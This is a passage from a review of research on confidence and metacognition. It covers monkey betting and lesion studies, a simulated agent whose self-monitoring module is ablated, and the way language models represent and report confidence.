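Φ = [n(correct, high) × n(wrong, low) − n(correct, low) × n(wrong, high)] / √[n(correct) × n(wrong) × n(high) × n(low)]

Suppose a monkey answers correctly on 60 of 100 trials, and bets high on 45 of the correct trials and 15 of the 40 errors. Phi is then (45 × 25 − 15 × 15) / 2,400, or 0.375. Phi is 0 when bets are unrelated to accuracy and 1 when they match it perfectly. The two monkeys averaged 0.57 and 0.45. These values were about the same at every mask delay, so the monkeys were not simply betting high whenever the mask came late.

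The recordings covered 87 neurons in the frontal eye field, 112 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 133 in the supplementary eye field (SEF), which lies in area 6. Activity in all three areas correlated with the bet. This correlation means little by itself, because the monkeys mostly bet high after correct choices, so any neuron that fires more on correct choices will also tend to fire more before high bets.

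Middlebrooks and Sommer therefore compared correct trials with high bets to correct trials with low bets. They analyzed neural activity after the choice but before the bet targets appeared. No neurons in the frontal eye field fired differently before high and low bets, and only four in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex did, no more than expected by chance. In the SEF, 20 neurons did, compared with about six expected by chance. Average firing across the SEF was only slightly higher before high bets (23.6 spikes per second) than before low ones (21.3).

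The difference in the SEF emerged about 200 milliseconds after the target appeared, before the monkey had reported its choice. Fifteen of the 20 neurons also carried a signal related to the choice. As in the parietal area LIP, choice and confidence seem to develop together.

Middlebrooks and Sommer argue that these neurons were not just anticipating a reward, because their firing differed between correct choices and errors even when the monkey made the same bet. This rules out a signal that reflects only the planned bet, but the neurons could still have encoded a graded expectation of reward. When a monkey bets high, it is probably more confident, on average, after a correct choice than after an error, and so expects more juice.

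### Bets on memories

Recordings cannot show whether betting depends on the SEF. To test this, Miyamoto, Osada and colleagues (2017), in *Causal neural network of metamemory for retrospection in primates*, silenced part of it in two monkeys that were betting on their own memory. Each trial began with four pictures shown one after another. After a few seconds, the monkey saw a test picture beside a "not seen" symbol. It had to move a joystick towards the picture if it had been one of the four, and towards the symbol if not. The monkey placed its bet four seconds later.

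A correct answer and a high bet earned 0.8 millilitres of juice for the first monkey and 1.1 for the second. A wrong answer and a high bet earned nothing and led to a ten-second timeout. A low bet earned either monkey 0.6 millilitres after a correct answer, and after a wrong one it earned the first monkey 0.5 and the second 0.4. Ignoring the timeout, the first monkey would earn the most juice by betting high when its chance of being right was above 0.71, and the second when it was above 0.44. Even a pure guess has a 0.5 chance of being right, so only the timeout gave the second monkey a reason to bet low. During training, the experimenters had adjusted the amounts until each monkey made both bets about equally often.

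The monkeys remembered the first and last pictures best and responded fastest to the last one. The researchers inferred that the monkeys retrieved the last picture, the "recent" memory, by a different process from the first three, the "remote" memories. "Remote" is relative here, since the third picture appeared only 1.2 seconds before the fourth.

Brain imaging then showed which areas were more active during the memory answer on trials that ended in a high bet. For remote pictures, the main site was in or at the border of area 9, on the upper surface of the prefrontal cortex. For recent pictures, it was the front part of the SEF. The monkeys' bets matched their accuracy better in sessions where activity at these sites differed more between high-bet and low-bet trials.

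Miyamoto and colleagues next injected muscimol into one site or the other, in both hemispheres, for nine sessions each. Silencing area 9 made the monkeys' bets a poorer guide to their accuracy on remote pictures, but not on recent or unseen ones. Silencing the front of the SEF made bets a poorer guide only on recent pictures. Salt water had no such effect at either site. Recognition memory did not change significantly in any condition, and the monkeys still remembered the first and last pictures best.

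Phi can change with the overall tendency to bet high, so a drop in phi does not necessarily mean a loss of metacognitive sensitivity. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with the difference between meta-*d′* and *d′*, which accounts for both bias and accuracy, and found the same contrast between the two sites.

The estimates behind this result are rough. The monkeys typically completed about 60 trials after each injection. Half of these tested a picture from the list, so if the experimenters tested each position equally often, only seven or eight trials per session tested the last picture. The effect of silencing the SEF on recent pictures was only just significant (p = 0.046), whereas the effect of silencing area 9 on remote pictures was much clearer (p = 0.001). With so few trials, a modest loss of memory could also have gone unnoticed.

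Neither injection affected bets on unseen pictures. For these bets, imaging had shown a possible signal in area 10, at the front tip of the brain, but it was too weak to survive statistical correction. A follow-up study, *Reversible Silencing of the Frontopolar Cortex Selectively Impairs Metacognitive Judgment on Non-experience* (Miyamoto, Setsuie and colleagues, 2018), found that area 10 was the only area active in judging confidence about unseen items, and that silencing it selectively impaired bets on those items. According to Juntendo University (2018), activity in area 10 predicted how well the monkeys bet on unseen items, and activity in area 9 predicted how well they bet on seen items.

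This division is surprising under signal detection theory. A monkey could answer every question in this task using one internal signal of how familiar a picture feels, and a single readout of that signal's distance from the boundary between "seen" and "not seen" would give its confidence. The separate effects of silencing areas 9 and 10 suggest that monkeys do not rely on a single readout, or at least not on one located in one place.

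### Damage to the prefrontal cortex and the speed of answers

*Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex* (Kwok, Cai and Buckley, 2019) studied permanent damage instead of temporary silencing. Surgeons had removed the upper dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, including the outer part of area 9, in three monkeys, and part of the orbitofrontal cortex in three others. Seven monkeys without surgery served as controls.

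The monkeys had to remember the position of a red cross. They touched the cross, then a blue square, and then chose between two red crosses, one of which was in the original position. The researchers varied the delay before the two crosses appeared in one version of the task, and the distance between the crosses in the other.

The researchers inferred confidence from response time, since the monkeys did not bet, wait or opt out. They counted each monkey's faster half of answers as confident and its slower half as unconfident. When the distance between the crosses varied, control monkeys and those with OFC damage were more accurate on fast answers than on slow ones, but monkeys with dorsolateral damage showed no such difference. When the delay varied, all three groups were more accurate on fast answers.

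The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, though the difference came close to significance in the version with varying distances (p = 0.061). This does not invalidate the result, because the main measure, metacognitive efficiency, corrects for accuracy. The control monkeys' baseline sensitivity was also low. On two of the three measures of sensitivity, four of the six control monkeys that completed this version scored below the 90th percentile of what random pairings of speed and accuracy would give. There was also only weak evidence that the damage mattered more in one version than in the other.

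Response time is a doubtful measure of confidence in monkeys. When Miyamoto and colleagues had monkeys bet on remembered pictures, correct answers were faster than errors. But correct answers followed by a high bet were no faster than correct answers followed by a low bet, and the same was true of errors. The monkeys therefore did not seem to use their response time when betting, even though it was related to accuracy. Subias and colleagues describe an experiment by Cai and colleagues in which monkeys used their reaction time as a cue to confidence only when their dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was disrupted.

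Response time is also a property of the choice itself, so damage that made monkeys hesitate at random would weaken the link between speed and accuracy even if their confidence was intact. Kwok and colleagues acknowledge that response time is a rough proxy for confidence. Its advantage is that the monkeys need no training in betting, so they cannot have learned to associate particular bets with particular cues.

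The OFC result appears to conflict with the rat experiment of Lak and colleagues, in which silencing the area disrupted confidence-based waiting. The damage was large enough to affect behavior, because the same monkeys were severely impaired on a card-sorting task in which the rule kept changing. Kwok and colleagues suggest that the OFC might contribute to confidence about perception but not about memory, or that it might matter only when an animal has to use its confidence to value something, which the position task did not require.

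The second explanation fits Lak and colleagues' suggestion that other areas compute confidence and the OFC uses it to predict outcomes. A rat weighs its chance of a reward when it decides how long to wait, but a monkey can answer quickly without doing so. However, the two experiments differ in many other ways. The rats made their choices about half an hour after an injection, while the monkeys did the task on average 22 months after surgery, which is long enough for other areas to compensate. A fair comparison would need to test monkeys with OFC damage on a task that has them wait or bet.

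### Choosing between skill and luck

All these judgements concern a choice that the animal has made or is making. In *Brain activity, disruption and connectivity comparisons identify origins of human metacognition*, Miyamoto, D'Ambrogio and colleagues (2026) asked whether monkeys can also predict how well they will do. Such a prediction is not strictly decision confidence, because there is no choice yet to be confident about.

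Four macaques chose between two patches of moving dots, knowing they would then have to judge which way the dots in the chosen patch were moving. A correct judgement of the white patch always earned a reward, but the share of dots moving together varied from 3% to 75%, so the judgement could be very hard or quite easy. All the dots in the blue patch moved together, which made the judgement easy, but the chance of a reward for a correct one ranged from 10%, shown by 10 dots, to 90%, shown by 90 dots.

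The best policy is to pick the white patch when the monkey is more likely to judge it correctly than to get a reward from the blue one. A monkey that would judge a white patch correctly 75% of the time should prefer it to a blue patch with 60 dots, but not to one with 90. Both patches moved downwards during this first stage. The experimenters then rotated the motion to the left or right, so the monkey could not work out the direction in advance.

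The monkeys took both probabilities into account but gave less weight to their own chance of success than to the odds shown by the dots. People who did a similar task weighted the two about equally. One of the four monkeys tracked its own performance poorly. Over all trials, it was no more likely to choose the white patch when its chance of success was higher, but it did follow its chance of success when the researchers left out the three hardest levels of motion.

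A monkey could do all this by learning how often each level of motion leads to a reward, without assessing itself. To test this, Miyamoto and colleagues compared the monkeys' accuracy on equally difficult white patches chosen over either a good blue option or a poor one. Choosing white over a good blue option makes sense only if the monkey expects to do well on that particular trial. The monkeys were more accurate on these trials.

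This suggests that the monkeys had some information about the current trial beyond its difficulty. However, they may also have tried harder after giving up a good alternative. In sessions where monkeys turned down better blue options more often, their accuracy gain was no larger. This is evidence against a general willingness to make an effort as the explanation, but the monkeys could still have tried harder on single trials.

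Brain imaging in three of the monkeys linked area 45a, on the side of the prefrontal cortex, to the monkey's own chance of success. It linked area 47/12o, at the border with the OFC, to the odds set by the environment. Later in the trial, when the monkeys judged the direction of the dots, activity in the frontal eye field and LIP reflected the chance of success, but activity in area 45a no longer did.

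The researchers then disrupted each area with focused ultrasound in three monkeys, two of which had also taken part in the imaging. For comparison, they also gave sham stimulation and stimulated an area not involved in the task. The table summarises the results when the monkeys chose between a white and a blue patch.

| What the researchers measured | Ultrasound to area 45a | Ultrasound to area 47/12o |
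|---|---|---|
| Influence of the monkey's own chance of success | Reversed | Largely spared |
| Influence of the odds shown by the dots | Largely spared | Weakened |
| Accuracy in judging direction afterwards | No significant change | No significant change |

When both patches were blue, so that only the odds mattered, the contrast was less clear. Ultrasound to area 47/12o made choices worse than in the control condition, while ultrasound to area 45a did not make them significantly worse. But the effects at the two sites did not differ significantly, so area 45a may also play some part in judging odds.

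After ultrasound to area 45a, the monkeys avoided the white patch more when it was easy than when it was hard. This reversal is puzzling because a monkey that had simply lost its estimate of success should have chosen the patch equally often in both cases. Miyamoto and colleagues suggest that the monkeys became averse to the white option because they no longer had a reliable estimate, and that this showed mainly on easy trials because they had relied on the estimate most there. But the monkeys must still have been able to tell easy patches from hard ones to avoid the easy ones more, so some information about difficulty evidently survived, and the ultrasound changed how they used it.

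### Selective effects on confidence

If an intervention disrupts an animal's bets but not its memory, the problem may have nothing to do with confidence. The animal might have forgotten what the bet symbols mean, lost interest in the larger reward, become more cautious, or had trouble keeping its answer in mind until the bet. The memory test doesn't depend on any of these factors, so accuracy would stay the same in every case.

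The experiments on remembered pictures make such explanations much less likely. Bets on remote, recent and unseen pictures were mixed within a session and involved the same symbols, payoffs and four-second wait, so a general problem with betting should have affected all three. It is also hard to argue that bets on remote pictures are just easier to disrupt, because silencing the front of the SEF disturbed bets on recent pictures but not on remote ones.

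The claim that area 9 and the SEF affect different bets also has a statistical advantage over the claim that a drug did not impair accuracy. It rests on a difference that the researchers detected (p = 0.007), rather than on their failure to detect one.

This selectivity rules out only causes that should affect every kind of bet equally. Bets on remote and recent pictures also draw on different memories. Area 9 might hold information about older pictures that the monkey uses for its bet but does not need for its answer. Silencing it would then remove some of the evidence behind the bet, while the circuit that turns evidence into confidence could remain intact. Miyamoto and colleagues prefer the view that area 9 and the SEF read confidence out of separate memory networks, but the behavioural results fit either account.

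These results also make it less likely that one prefrontal area assesses all of a monkey's judgements. Silencing an area that combined different kinds of confidence, as the rat OFC seems to do for smells and sounds, should instead make every kind of bet worse.

Unlike the rat experiment, which kept the reward constant, the ultrasound experiment compares a probability that depends on the animal with one that does not. After ultrasound to area 45a, the monkeys still took the odds of a reward into account. They could not have done this if the ultrasound had caused a general failure to predict rewards.

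However, the monkeys' own chance of success depended on how many dots in a patch moved together, while the odds depended on how many dots the patch contained. Disrupting area 45a might therefore have impaired the monkeys' use of motion as a cue to reward rather than their estimates of their own ability. The imaging offers some evidence against this, because activity in area 45a followed the monkeys' average accuracy at each level of motion better than it followed the motion itself. But average accuracy at a given level of motion is also the average reward for choosing a patch with that motion, which a monkey could learn from experience without representing its own ability.

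## Removing the self-monitoring module from a simulated agent

Researchers who silence part of a brain with a drug cannot be sure exactly which cells it reached or what those cells were connected to. Researchers who build an artificial neural network know every connection and can switch off one component precisely. Phua (2025) did this with small simulated agents that, like the rats of Lak and colleagues, made a choice and then showed how confident they were in it. Removing the self-model module left the choices about as accurate as before but made confidence useless as a guide to accuracy. Most of this result follows from how Phua connected the parts, although it looks like a cleaner version of the rat experiment.

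### The agent and its bet

The agents moved around a simple grid world. On each trial, an agent went to a zone where one of two cues appeared briefly in visual noise, then to one of two response zones to indicate which cue had appeared. On half of the trials, a signal after the choice prompted the agent to output its confidence from 0 to 1. A number above 0.5 counted as a bet, which won a point if the choice was correct and lost one if it was wrong. A lower number scored nothing. Phua calls this opting out, but the agent has already chosen by then, so each of these trials has both a choice and a confidence value, and the type-2 AUROC can be calculated.

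Four parts of the agent matter here:

- The workspace is a shared memory with four slots of 16 numbers each, which holds the cue while the agent moves. It follows global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes.
- The action module reads the workspace and gives a score to each of seven possible actions.
- The self-model receives a summary of the workspace, the seven action scores, the agent's running memory and two measures of uncertainty, 89 numbers in all.
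- The confidence output converts the self-model's state into the number between 0 and 1.

Phua trained the agents to act by having them copy a program that always had the right answer. This could not teach them confidence, because a program that never errs provides no examples of the agent's own mistakes. Phua therefore compared the agent's intended answer with the truth whenever it had to report, and set *y* to 1 if the two matched and to 0 if they did not. The training then adjusted the network to reduce this penalty on the confidence *c*:

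penalty = −[y log c + (1 − y) log(1 − c)]

Suppose the self-model is in the same state on ten trials and the agent is right on nine of them. The average penalty is 0.55 if confidence *c* is 0.6, 0.33 if it is 0.9 and 0.47 if it is 0.99. The penalty is lowest at 0.9, the actual share of correct choices, so training pushes confidence towards the probability that the agent's choice is correct. This probability is the definition of decision confidence. Animals have to learn to estimate it from rewards, without labelled errors, and Phua leaves open whether the agents could do the same.

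### The effect of zeroing the self-model

Phua trained 20 agents from different random starting points and tested each one intact and with its self-model's state set to zero. Removing or zeroing a component is called ablation.

| Average of 20 agents | Self-model intact | Self-model zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88.5% | 88.2% |
| Type-2 AUROC | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Confidence | Higher when accuracy was higher | Stuck near 0.54 |

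The AUROC was exactly 0.50 in all 20 ablated agents. This happens when confidence never varies, because every comparison between a correct trial and an error is then a tie, which counts as half. If confidence had varied at random, the AUROC would have been slightly above 0.50 in some agents and slightly below it in others.

The confidence output happened to produce 0.54 when it received only zeros, so this value is not an estimate of anything. A confidence estimate based only on the agent's overall record would have been about 0.88.

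The bets would barely have revealed the loss. Since 0.54 is above 0.5, an ablated agent would bet almost every time and average 0.76 points per bet. An agent that bet only on its correct choices would average just 0.88 points per opportunity. As with the patient GY's stakes, the payoffs give an agent that performs above chance little reason not to bet. The AUROC avoids this problem by using the confidence values directly.

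As a control, Phua replaced the self-model's state with noise or shuffled it instead of setting it to zero. The AUROC again fell to about 0.50, so the confidence output depends on the content of that state, not just on the presence of activity.

In another control, Phua disabled the workspace but kept the self-model. The agents declined to bet on 14% of trials instead of 4%, so they did not become more confident when the self-model had nothing to indicate an error. The AUROC averaged 0.49. But the action module depends on the workspace too, so disabling the workspace also removes the evidence for the choice. If choices fall to chance, metacognitive sensitivity has to be zero, as Fleming and Lau point out, whatever the state of the self-model.

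### What the wiring guaranteed

The connections in this experiment amount to three functions:

action = f(workspace)

self-model = g(workspace, action scores, memory, uncertainty)

confidence = h(self-model)

The self-model is not an input to the first function, so zeroing it cannot change the choice. It is the only input to the third function, so zeroing it turns every confidence value into the constant h(0). The dissociation between choice and confidence therefore follows from how the functions are connected, before any training. So does the result of the noise control, because noise unrelated to the trial cannot predict whether the choice was correct.

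The wiring explains everything except the 0.3-point difference in accuracy. Phua writes in one place that actions bypass the self-model, and in another that they do not depend *exclusively* on it. The difference could come from a weak connection between the self-model and actions, or from testing the intact and ablated agents on different trials.

Phua chose this routing so that the ablation would not impair task performance. In a later experiment, the standard agent routed its actions through the self-model. Zeroing the module in that agent could disrupt both choice and confidence, because it would also remove the action module's input.

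Muscimol disturbed rats' waiting but spared their odour choices, which was evidence about how the rat's brain is organised because its wiring is unknown. The organisation of Phua's agents was known in advance, so the ablation could only confirm it. The ablation is still a useful check on the measures because it shows that the type-2 AUROC detects a complete loss of the confidence signal, which accuracy and betting scores would miss.

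Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans avoided this kind of guaranteed result in an earlier simulation, reported in *Know thyself* (2010). They trained 15 pairs of networks, in which the first network located a stimulus and the second bet high or low on the answer. To imitate blindsight, they added noise to the first network's input, so that any dissociation would have to come from how the trained networks handled poor evidence. They rejected cutting the connections between the two networks because this "would obviously result in a dissociation".

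Accuracy hardly changed, but the share of advantageous bets (high after a correct answer or low after an error) fell from 66% to 48.5%, which Pasquali and colleagues describe as chance. Their figures also allow a rough calculation of the type-2 AUROC, with high and low bets as the only two levels of confidence:

| Input | Accuracy | High bets after correct answers | High bets after errors | Type-2 AUROC |
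|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 80.0% | 63% | 23% | 0.70 |
| Noisy | 78.5% | 37% | 9% | 0.64 |

With noisy input, the networks were still four times as likely to bet high after a correct answer as after an error. Random bets with the same share of high bets would have been advantageous only 39% of the time. The noise mainly changed the networks' confidence bias, making them bet low more often, and reduced their sensitivity only a little. Without a guaranteed outcome, the dissociation was much weaker than in Phua's agents.

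### "Synthetic blindsight" and "double dissociation"

Phua describes the ablated agents as a synthetic analogue of blindsight. People with blindsight have damage to the primary visual cortex and can discriminate stimuli in a part of the visual field where they report seeing nothing. According to *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, they usually call their answers guesses, and their confidence, even when high, is a poor indicator of whether they are right. The ablated agents likewise make good choices but have uninformative confidence.

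Blindsight, however, follows damage near the start of visual processing, whereas Phua removed a module that monitors later stages. *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* simulates the human damage more closely by reducing activity in the first layer of a trained network to 1% of its normal level. The network could still discriminate the stimuli well, but its confidence no longer predicted its accuracy (meta-*d′* was about 0), even though no confidence module had been removed. Blindsight-like behaviour can therefore result from poor evidence alone, so it does not show that a separate monitor has failed.

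The blindsight label also suggests a loss of awareness, which is disputed even in patients. In *Seeing without Seeing?*, Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) reproduced the usual blindsight findings in a patient known as GR, but a further experiment suggested that GR's vision was conscious, though severely degraded. Phua's agents could not report whether they saw anything. They only produced a number trained to predict their errors.

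Phua also calls the result a double dissociation, but the experiment shows only a single one, because no intervention impaired the choices while sparing confidence. Disabling the workspace does not qualify, since it eliminated metacognitive sensitivity too.

Phua presents the agents as "reference implementations" of theories of consciousness and does not claim that they are conscious. Phua takes their success on such tests as a warning that a system can pass without feeling anything. The self-model test comes from higher-order theories, which hold that a state is conscious only if the system represents itself as being in that state.

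### What the agents learned

The wiring allowed confidence to track accuracy, but the intact agents had to learn this through training, so their AUROC of 0.92 was not built in. If every cue were equally hard, an ideal judge with one noisy reading per trial and an accuracy of 88.5% would score only about 0.84 under the noise model. Cue clarity varied between trials, so some of the agents' score probably comes from telling clear cues from unclear ones rather than from detecting errors among equally clear cues.

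The agents also learned a compact code, in which the self-model's 64 numbers varied along only about two independent dimensions. Phua compared the self-model with principal component analysis, which compresses data by keeping the directions in which they vary most. The self-model's state predicted correct choices better, by about 5% in AUROC, so it had kept information relevant to accuracy and not just the largest sources of variation.

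It is less clear how much the self-model added to the information in its inputs. Two of those inputs already measured uncertainty, and the gap between the highest action scores is another simple indicator of confidence. A module that only passed these signals on could also have produced a high AUROC with a compact code.

In one of the 20 agents, the intact self-model failed, with an AUROC of about 0.5. Phua reports that this agent's workspace slots held no information about whether the choice was correct. Yet a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the workspace's activity, predicted correctness better than the self-model did. These findings are hard to reconcile unless the workspace held a weak signal that Phua's first measure missed. Phua suggests that the self-model amplifies strong signals but destroys weak ones.

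Zeroing the self-model in the ablated agents leaves the workspace and action scores intact, so any information they contain about the likely accuracy of the choice is still there, but the confidence output has no access to it. In this experiment at least, the ablation clearly removed a readout and not the evidence behind it. The muscimol experiment in rats could not distinguish between the two.

### Whether a module does anything useful

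The agent remained accurate after the ablation, so the self-model evidently contributed little or nothing to its choices. In *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration*, Xie (2026) tested whether such modules can help an agent act. Xie's agents searched for food and avoided predators while receiving signals from modules that estimated confidence and predicted the agent's own future internal states. Over 20 training runs, these modules did not help significantly. The confidence signal barely varied (in one agent Xie examined closely, it stayed near 0.47), and changing it artificially had almost no effect on the agent's actions.

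Training probably explains the difference from Phua's agents. Phua penalised confidence that did not match the agent's accuracy, whereas Xie trained the confidence module only through its predictions of the network's internal states. Building a confidence output into an agent is therefore not enough to make that output carry information about accuracy.

Xie then made the agents' behaviour depend on the modules, for example by letting low confidence increase exploration. In the harder environment, these agents collected 1.08 pieces of food per death, compared with 0.90 when the modules were optional extras (p = 0.06). But agents with no self-monitoring collected 1.03, and slightly larger networks without it collected 1.18. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that self-monitoring helped.

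Ablation also cannot reveal what a module computes. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) demonstrates this with small language models in which one module stores who holds each object and another stores where each person is. To answer "Where is the football?", the first module can send the holder's name for the second to look up, or it can send a finished answer for the second to pass on. He and Wu trained two models with the same architecture on different data. Both answered almost every question correctly, and both failed when the researchers cut the connection between the modules.

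To tell the models apart, He and Wu replaced the message with one from a different input. In the original input, Jeff had the football in the room and Bill was at the hospital. The new message came from an input where Bill had the football in the kitchen. After the swap, a model that ignores the message should output "room", one that passes on a finished answer should output "kitchen", and one that looks up Bill in its own memory should output "hospital". One model passed on the finished answer in 511 of 512 cases, and the other looked up the new name in all 512.

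A similar swap could test Phua's self-model by giving it the workspace from a trial with a clear first cue, together with action scores that strongly favour the second. If the self-model estimates whether the agent's own choice is right, confidence should fall sharply, because the choice contradicts the evidence. If it tracks only how clear the cue is, or how decisive the action scores are, confidence should stay high. Zeroing the module would flatten confidence whichever of the three it tracks.

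## Removing an uncertainty head from a language model

Phua decided in advance which parts of each agent could influence its choices. In a language model, the effect of removing a confidence component depends on how developers added it. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It converts the text so far into a long list of numbers, called features, and uses them to score every possible next token.

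An uncertainty head is a small output module that estimates whether a language model's answer is right. Developers can attach one to a finished model or train the two together. Even a model with no head contains signals related to uncertainty, which are spread through the network and help shape what it writes.

### A head on a finished model

Take an invented model with only two features, *h*. It answers "yes" if the first feature is positive and "no" if it is negative. The second feature tends to be higher on questions that the model gets right. A head converts the features into an estimate of the probability that the answer is right:

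u = σ(v·h)

v·h is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight in *v*, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns that sum into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the weights after training are 0 and 2.

| Question | Features | Answer | Estimate with the head | Estimate with *v* set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3, 1 | Yes | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Second | 3, −0.5 | Yes | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Third | −2, 0.5 | No | 0.73 | 0.50 |

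Setting *v* to zero leaves every answer unchanged, because the answers do not depend on *v*. The estimates all become 0.5, so the type-2 AUROC falls to chance. But the second feature still varies from question to question, and a new head trained on *h* could recover the old estimates.

A weighted sum could not have used the first feature in the same way. Strong evidence for "yes" and strong evidence for "no" should both give high confidence, but a weight that raises the estimate at +3 lowers it at −3. A linear head therefore works only if the network has already computed something like the strength of its evidence regardless of direction. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) uses a linear head on a real model's last layer so that any success must come from the model's features rather than from the head's own calculations.

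Other heads do more of the computation themselves. In *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks as heads to detect false claims in a language model's text. The heads take as input the probabilities of the most likely tokens and the model's attention patterns, which show how strongly it draws on each preceding token. They froze the language model while training the heads, so its text did not change.

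Each head's score measures how well it flagged false claims without flagging true ones. On biographies written by Mistral 7B, an open model, the head scored 0.66, compared with 0.29 for random flagging and 0.50 for the best method that needed no labelled examples. It also beat random flagging on seven topics absent from its training, scoring 0.34 to 0.56 against 0.10 to 0.26.

Deleting such a head would remove confidence and leave accuracy intact, as silencing the orbitofrontal cortex does in rats. But in the model, as in Phua's agents, the wiring guarantees that accuracy won't change. The rats also used their confidence to decide how long to wait, whereas the language model doesn't use the head's output.

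### A head trained with the model

Joint training changes the features as well as the head. Let *y* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let λ be the weight that training gives to confidence relative to the answers. With the penalty that Phua used, each example pushes the features in proportion to:

λ(y − u)v

If the toy model's first answer is wrong, *y* − *u* is −0.88, so training lowers the second feature. This does not directly change the first feature, but in a real network the same weights help compute many features, so an adjustment that improves the confidence estimate can also change answers.

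Setting *v* to zero after joint training still leaves the trained model's answers unchanged, but it does not restore the answers the model would have given if it had been trained without the head. To measure how the confidence penalty affected the answers, researchers have to train a second model without it and compare the two. Similarly, weeks of practice at waiting may have affected how the rats judged odours, and silencing the orbitofrontal cortex afterwards would not undo this.

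An early example of joint training is the "P(IK)" head, short for the probability that "I know", which Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) described in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question from a model, then trained the head and the whole model together to predict the share that were correct. In their largest model, the head separated new trivia questions that the model usually answered correctly from the rest with an AUROC of 0.86. On a story-completion task, the AUROC was only 0.61, but it rose to 0.85 when the training included that task.

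P(IK), like the monkeys' choice between skill and luck, is a prediction made before any answer, so it too could reflect the difficulty of the task rather than the subject's own ability. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models trained on different text. On questions that only the first model answered correctly, its head gave an average of 0.46 and the second model's head gave 0.41. On questions that only the second model answered correctly, the first model's head gave an average of 0.41 and the second's gave 0.48. The heads had therefore learned a little about their own models.

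Later systems train a model to write its confidence as part of its response, so there is no separate head to remove. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) rewards correct answers and penalises the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome. Confidence then matched accuracy much more closely, and accuracy was maintained. *From Critic to Confidence* (2026) trains models to estimate prices and the carbohydrate content of food. Its models made smaller errors when trained only on correct answers than when trained on answers and confidence together, but their confidence was then only weakly related to those errors.

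Confidence training can also change answers considerably. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, improved from 54.2% to 77.4% on a multiple-choice test after being trained to state suitable confidence levels. Training on shuffled confidence levels brought no gain. The cause is uncertain, because the model trained on shuffled levels wrote long explanations from which the scoring program usually could not extract an answer and a confidence level. Some of the improvement may therefore come from tidier formatting.

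### Rescaling confidence inside the network

A model's token probabilities are themselves a measure of confidence. To get them, the model raises *e* to the power of each token's score and divides each result by the sum of the results. If two possible answers have scores of 2 and 0, the first gets a probability of e²/(e² + 1), or 88%. Dividing both scores by 4 gives 0.5 and 0, and the probability falls to 62%. The top answer stays the same because its score is still higher. The number that divides the scores is called the temperature.

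| Gap between the two scores | Confidence at temperature 1 | Confidence at temperature 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 62% |
| 1 | 73% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 53% |

With two options, the higher temperature lowers confidence on every trial but doesn't change how the trials rank by confidence, so the type-2 AUROC stays the same. Only the confidence bias changes, as it would if every wait were two seconds longer. With more than two options, the ranking can change because confidence depends on the scores of all the losing options.

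Real models can need corrections this large. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found that a temperature of 4.1 best matched the confidence of OpenAI's GPT-4o to its accuracy on factual questions. Token probabilities are less informative in models that reason at length before answering. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the probability of the final answer then reflects how well it fits the preceding reasoning, which may be wrong.

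*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied "entropy neurons", which act much like a temperature control, in models including GPT-2 and LLaMA2 7B. Just before scoring the tokens, these models divide the features by a measure of their overall size. Entropy neurons add to that size in directions that have almost no direct effect on the scores. If the features have a length of 3 and a neuron adds 4 at right angles, the length becomes 5. Dividing by 5 instead of 3 shrinks every score to 60% of its former value.

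The researchers ablated these neurons by fixing their activity at its average. This changed the entropy of the output, or how evenly the model spread its probabilities, but rarely changed the most probable token, so accuracy at predicting the next token could hardly change. The effect was largest in GPT-2 Small when a passage appeared twice and the model could predict the second copy with high confidence. Preventing one neuron from rising above its average then cut the entropy by up to 70%, making the model even more confident.

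On ordinary text, the same neuron slightly lowered the probability of correct predictions but limited the penalty when the model was confidently wrong. Stolfo and colleagues also identified "token frequency neurons", which move the model's predicted probabilities towards or away from each token's overall frequency. Because these neurons raise some tokens' scores and lower others, they can change which token the model ranks as most likely.

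Ablating entropy neurons resembles silencing the pulvinar in monkeys, which changed how often the animals opted out but not how well they categorised. However, the ablation raises confidence, whereas the silencing appeared to lower it. The comparison is also imperfect because an entropy neuron's activity varies with the text, so removing it affects some predictions more than others and could change metacognitive sensitivity as well as bias. A change in entropy does not show whether sensitivity, bias or both have changed.

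### Changing what a model says about its confidence

Users often ask a model to state its confidence in words or as a percentage. Researchers can change these statements by steering. They subtract the model's average features on low-confidence trials from those on high-confidence trials, then add or subtract the difference while the model processes a new question.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, used this method to find where Gemma 3 27B forms its stated confidence in answers to trivia questions. Steering worked at the line break just after the answer, before the model had to state its confidence. It also worked where that statement began, but only in later layers. This suggests that the model stores information about confidence as soon as it has an answer and retrieves it when needed.

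To check that the line break carried confidence and not just the content of the answer, the researchers moved features between trials. Features from a low-confidence trial lowered the stated confidence on a high-confidence trial more than features from another high-confidence trial did. The researchers also replaced the features at the line break with an average, which is the closest equivalent to silencing a brain area. This only partly disrupted stated confidence, so the information seems to have other routes to the model's output, unlike in the case of the toy head.

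In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) traced excessive confidence in language models to a small set of components. They replaced the activity of ten components with fixed averages while the models rated answers to factual questions. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.30 in Qwen2.5-3B and from 0.57 to 0.02 in Llama-3.2-3B.

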